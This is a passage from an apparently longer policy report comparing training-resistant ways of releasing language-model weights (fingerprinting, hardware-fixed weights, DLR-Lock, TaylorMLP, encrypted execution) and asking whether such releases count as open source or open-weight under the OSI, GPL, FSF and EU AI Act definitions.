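OML also uses fingerprints to detect unauthorized use after it happens. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to certain secret questions. If the owner suspects that somebody is running the model without permission, they can ask one of these questions and check for the unusual answer. The threat of discovery may deter companies that offer the model to the public, but it doesn't stop someone from training and using a copy in private.

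### Weights in silicon

Shevlane's list of techniques included building a model into hardware. In 2026, the chip company Taalas built the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into the circuits of a chip. It did this for speed, because the chip doesn't have to fetch the weights from separate memory. Nobody can overwrite the weights, which also rules out ordinary fine-tuning on the chip.

But users can still fine-tune a model with fixed weights by training an adapter, as QLoRA does with frozen weights. Taalas says its chip accepts LoRA adapters, which sit in rewritable memory beside the fixed circuits. Because Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a user can train an adapter on an ordinary GPU and load it onto the chip. The chip stores coarsely rounded weights, so the adapter may work better if the user trains it on a copy rounded the same way.

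Putting an unpublished model on such a chip would remove that convenience. Users could still try to train an adapter with the two-pass method, which would take less time on a very fast chip. If the chip had no slot for adapters, they would have only the model's outputs to work with. The weights would still be in the chip's circuits, where a laboratory equipped to photograph the layers might be able to read them. The developer could not withdraw a chip after selling it unless the chip also needed a renewable key.

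## Legal and licensing texts: does a release that resists training count as open?

A release that resists training usually isn't open source, because the main definitions require developers to publish a work in the form they would use to modify it. It can still be called open-weight, which is a looser term. A release with only four-bit weights is a hard case, because anyone can train them but the developer may be keeping a higher-precision version.

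### What counts as source code

The current version of the Open Source Definition (1.9, from 2007) lists ten criteria for software. A program must come with source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. Deliberately obfuscated source and the output of a translator don't qualify. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) justifies this requirement on the grounds that people can improve a program only by modifying it, so modification has to be easy.

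These rules exclude several of the releases in this report. A compiled model is the output of a translator, and TaylorMLP's coefficients deliberately disguise the original weights. DLR-Lock is less clear-cut, because every number in the locked model is readable. But an automatic procedure produces the locked network from the original to make it hard to modify, which defeats the purpose of the rules.

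The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007), or GPL, uses the same test. Anyone who distributes a program in compiled form must also supply its source, meaning the preferred form for modifying it. The source can omit anything that users can regenerate automatically. Unpacking it must not require a special password or key, so an encrypted weight file can't meet that condition.

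Version 3 also covers tivoization, the practice of building hardware that rejects modified software, named after the TiVo video recorder. Companies that sell consumer devices containing GPL software must supply any keys that users need to install a changed version. This rule wouldn't help most customers of a system like the Weight Custody Manifest, because a server in a company's data centre isn't a consumer product. The rule also doesn't apply if nobody, including the manufacturer, can install changed software on the device, so a chip with the weights built into its circuits, like the one from Taalas, would probably be exempt. In both cases the distributor would still have to supply the source.

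The GPL binds people who distribute somebody else's work. A developer that owns a model could therefore release a locked file under the GPL without breaking the licence, but recipients without the source couldn't meet the terms when they passed the file on. The developer would also give up any legal power to stop people from breaking the lock in order to exercise their rights under the licence.

### The definition for AI

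In 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it for any purpose and to share it. It describes the preferred form for modification as the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A draft checklist for the definition drew on the Model Openness Framework, a 2024 proposal for judging how complete and open a model release is. The OSPO Alliance (2025) described a plan to release new versions of the definition as necessary, but version 1.0 was still current in July 2026.

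The same requirements apply to weights released on their own, and many open-weight models therefore fail to meet them even when no technical measure blocks training. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia and OLMo met it, while Llama 2 and Mixtral did not.

Suppose OLMo's developer replaced the published weights with a DLR-Lock version and left the code and data information public. The definition doesn't specify which set of parameters a developer must publish. But the developer would presumably keep making its own changes to the ordinary weights, so the locked weights would not be the preferred form for making changes.

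### Permission and practical ability

A developer could also try to keep a model from becoming an agent by forbidding agentic training in the licence. Such a licence would fail the Open Source Definition, which requires licences to allow modified versions and every field of use. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that the foundation also objects to such restrictions, calling licences with lists of banned uses nonfree and unethical.

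A licence can permit everything while a technical lock makes the file difficult to modify. The foundation's definition of free software, set out in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, requires the freedom to modify to be practical as well as legal. It has covered tivoization since version 1.80 and obfuscated code since version 1.92. It also requires that people be able to run a program without contacting the developer, which rules out any release that needs a renewed key or permission for each query.

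The GNU Project accepts that a free program may contain arbitrary nuisances, because users can publish versions without them. SpecDef might be acceptable for the same reason, since anyone can remove its extra layers by merging them. On this view, a lock on training is compatible with free software only if users can remove it.

People who prefer the term "open source" don't always apply this practical test to hardware. The GNU Project's *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* complains that people generally describe the programs in many locked Android devices as open source, even though users can't usefully run modified versions. Someone who published the inference software for a hardware-locked model under an open licence could make a similar claim, but it would not cover the weights.

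Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation, has applied the principle to AI models. He argues that people who modify a model on one platform must be able to copy their version to any other platform that can run it. A TEE that let users train an adapter but never export it would not meet this requirement.

### The EU's exemption

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Article 53(2) exempts models with a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute them. To qualify, as inno3's *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses* points out, the provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

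The European Commission explains how it interprets these rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. At six operations per weight for each token, a model with 8 billion weights reaches that threshold after training on about 2 trillion tokens, so the rules can apply to fairly small models.

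The guidelines also cover the open-source exemption. They are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) predicts that the guidelines will change as the technology develops.

A quantized model can qualify for the exemption, but a hardware-locked model shouldn't, because its provider doesn't publish readable weights. A provider using DLR-Lock could argue that it has published every weight of the model it offers, under a licence that permits changes. A regulator could reply that permission to modify the model means little when the provider has deliberately made it hard to modify. The provider could avoid the dispute by preparing the documentation, which is all the exemption would let it skip.

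### NTIA's three consequences

NTIA's 2024 report lists three consequences of making weights widely available, though the report is not a legal test. People can customize the model, the developer loses control over its use, and users can run it on their own hardware without sharing their data. The customization NTIA describes includes quantizing a model, removing some of its weights and merging it with other models, even though none of these needs new training data.

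Most training locks restrict customization but still allow local use, and they don't let the developer withdraw a model after release. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which no single party can stop the copying, and a model locked with DLR-Lock could spread the same way. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model needs a more restrictive method, such as a trusted execution environment (TEE) with an expiring key.

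### The forms of release compared

This table assumes that the developer attaches a permissive licence, so the limits come from the files and hardware:

| Form of release | Run | Inspect | Modify | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 16-bit weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantized | Yes, often on cheaper hardware | Only the rounded weights | Yes, starting from rounded values | Yes |
| Compiled | On supported devices | Partly, with reverse engineering | After conversion to a trainable format | Yes |
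| Disguised (TaylorMLP) | Yes, but slower | Only the coefficients, until someone recovers the weights | With adapters, or fully after recovery | Yes |
| Rebuilt (DLR-Lock) | Yes, but slower on short prompts | Yes, but not the original network | Yes, at higher cost | Yes |
| Hardware-locked | On approved hardware, while permission lasts | No | Only as the approved software allows | Only the encrypted file |
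| Homomorphically encrypted | Only if the developer decrypts the outputs | No | Only if the developer decrypts the changed model's outputs | Only the encrypted file |

Anyone can copy an encrypted model, but the freedom to share it is worth less because the copy is useless without the approved hardware or the developer's help. Someone who receives a quantized or rebuilt model can do everything with it that the sender can.

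### Is a four-bit file the preferred form?

None of these definitions sets a minimum numerical precision. The AI definition lists weights as an example of parameters and suggests that developers might also publish intermediate checkpoints and the final optimizer state, but it doesn't mention rounding.

The GNU Project offers a usable rule: the source is whatever form the developer changes in order to develop the program. A compiled program counts as its own source only if the developer always edits the compiled version and has no other source. Applied to weights, the rule gives different answers for files that look the same:

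| How the developer works | Preferred form under this rule |
|---|---|
| Rounds a finished 16-bit model and keeps the original for further work | The 16-bit original |
| Trains the model for four bits and keeps more precise copies of the weights for further training | The more precise copies |
| Makes all later changes to the four-bit weights and keeps no other version | The four-bit file |

The leaked miqu files were a rounded copy of a 16-bit model, so they were not the preferred form. The gpt-oss release is harder to classify. OpenAI rounded the model's expert weights during post-training, so the four-bit file is the model it tested and intended people to run. But developers who train a model for a low-bit format usually keep a more precise copy of each weight. If OpenAI still has such copies and would use them for its next round of training, they are the preferred form.

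The developer's hidden copies can matter even though both versions give the same outputs. Suppose the available levels are 0.5 apart and a hidden copy is 0.26, which rounds to 0.5. If training lowers the copy by 0.04 per step, it reaches 0.22 after one step and now rounds to 0. An outsider who starts from the published 0.5 needs seven steps to reach 0.22. Rounding removes the information about which weights are close to changing.

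inno3, which has drafted a note that software authors can attach to existing licences, reaches a similar conclusion. Under its June 2026 draft, distributors must supply the forms they actually use to modify a model, "without degradation". The draft also mentions quantization tables as part of what a licence can cover. A company that worked from a 16-bit master and distributed only a four-bit file would fall short. Someone who had only ever received the four-bit file wouldn't have to find the master. The note applies to models built into software under licences like the GPL, and a court could reject its interpretation.

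The GPL's exception for material that users can regenerate supports the same view. Given the right settings, users can round the master to four bits, but nobody can recover the master from the rounded file. A developer could therefore reasonably use the exception to leave out the four-bit version, but not the master.

Another approach is to ask what people modify in practice. In May 2025, developers of Debian, a free operating system, debated whether the preferred form of an AI model is its weights or its training data. The message *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025) gives the example of a spam filter. Its author keeps training it on new messages but hasn't saved all the old ones, so further changes start from the trained model. Someone could defend four-bit files in the same way, since people with only one GPU might even prefer them.

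The four-bit file is convenient, but that doesn't make the master unnecessary, because people who receive the master can choose either version. The Open Source Initiative wants everyone to be as able as the original developers to take a system in a new direction. This is a better standard than convenience because it doesn't depend on a user's hardware. If OpenAI kept a more precise version of gpt-oss, the published file fails this standard, although the practical loss is probably small, since NVIDIA successfully fine-tuned the smaller model from the published weights. OpenAI has no duty to release a master, because the Apache 2.0 licence doesn't require anyone to supply source code.

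Some people in the free software movement would not consider even a 16-bit master enough. In the Debian debate, Soren Stoutner (2025) considered training data one of the preferred forms and wanted Debian to require it for models in its main collection. In slides for its talk at FOSDEM 2025, a conference for open-source developers, the Free Software Foundation called for free training data and enough material to retrain a model from scratch.

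### Open-weight or open-access?

Casper and colleagues count a model as open-weight if users can run the full model independently. They therefore exclude hardware locking, homomorphic encryption and split inference (in which the developer keeps some layers on its own server), but discuss these methods as possible intermediate stages before a full release, during which the developer can watch for problems. Quantized files and DLR-Lock models are open-weight by this standard, since users can run them on their own.

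OML, the permission-based scheme from Cheng and colleagues, is not open source under the Open Source AI Definition, because people must be able to use an open source system without asking permission, and OML users need the owner to approve every query. Cheng and colleagues call the scheme "open-access" and compare it to a compiled program, which people can run without seeing how it works. They also describe the released model as independent of its creator, which is true only in the sense that the owner can't change the file.

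Slides for the project describe openness inconsistently. Cheng and colleagues first explain "open" as including the ability to fine-tune, then define it as open-access "instead of 'open-weight'". Among the weaknesses, they list less flexibility and less freedom for users to change the model. "Open-access" is a reasonable name for a model that people can download and run under supervision, as long as readers don't assume that users can also adapt it.

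Sakamoto and colleagues list four benefits of open weights: portability across hardware and software, inspection and auditing, use as checkpoints, and fine-tuning. They argue that DLR-Lock constrains only fine-tuning.

The paper's own results suggest that the lock constrains users more than that. People use a checkpoint mainly as a starting point for further training, which the lock makes expensive. The locked model is also less portable, because it needs a custom GPU program to avoid large delays, and someone would have to write an equivalent for other hardware. Locking also lowered the models' benchmark scores. Still, users keep far more freedom than with a TEE, since they can read, copy and run everything without permission.

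### The case for partial openness

Whether a locked release is an improvement depends on what the developer would otherwise do. NTIA assesses the risks and benefits of open weights by comparing them with those of closed models and existing technology, and a similar comparison is useful here. If the developer would otherwise offer only a hosted model, a locked release would, for example, let a hospital or bank process confidential records on its own machines and let researchers repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. If the developer would otherwise publish ordinary weights, a locked release mostly leaves users worse off.

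A locked release may also be less adaptable than a closed model. Casper and colleagues note that some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service. Someone who wants to teach a model a company's writing style might find such a service more useful than a local model with a strong lock. But the customer has to send the training data to the developer, which could rule out using the service with medical records.

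The GNU Project accepts that some nonfree releases come closer to freedom than others, but considers them all equally unethical. The Free Software Foundation, however, says people may be justified in using a nonfree machine learning system for a vital job, such as diagnosing disease, when the developer has a moral reason to withhold the training data (quoted in FOSS Force, 2025). Even then, users must be able to train the system further, retrain it from scratch, or both. An effective training lock would block further training, and withholding the data could make retraining from scratch impractical.

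### Costs to fine-tuners, auditors and safety researchers

Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that people with harmless purposes also need more compute to fine-tune a locked model. If adding a language to a model takes 100 GPU-hours with ordinary weights, it would take about 640 to 2,500 with DLR-Lock, based on the factors of 6.4 and 25 from its main test. A small university group might have to give up the project.

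Resistance to training could burden honest users more than attackers. Once somebody shares a recovered model, attackers can adapt it at the ordinary cost, while a company that respects the developer's terms still has to pay more for each adaptation.

Each kind of lock limits auditors differently. With a TEE, they can use an attestation to check which software is running, but they can't inspect the weights to see what the model has learned. With DLR-Lock, they can read every weight, but any method that uses gradients to trace the cause of an output has to compute them through the slow chains. Tools designed for ordinary MLPs may also need changes. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights, which investigators could use to trace harmful versions. A lock that rewrites the weights might interfere with those methods, though nobody appears to have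 tested this.

Safety researchers often need to modify a model to test it. Casper and colleagues argue that evaluations of open-weight models should include fine-tuning, pruning and other tampering, because attackers can use all of them. They knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Outside researchers therefore have to do much of this work, and they need many runs because an attack that fails at one learning rate may succeed at another. If a group can afford 100 fine-tuning runs on the original model, a training-resistant version that makes each run 25 times as expensive leaves it with four. The group might then miss an attack that works and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

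A developer could reduce these drawbacks by giving selected researchers the unlocked weights. NTIA describes this kind of access as one point on a spectrum between closed and open. Selective access wouldn't make the release open source, because the Open Source Initiative forbids discrimination between groups of users. The developer would also decide who may test its claims, and any researcher with a copy of the unlocked weights could leak them.
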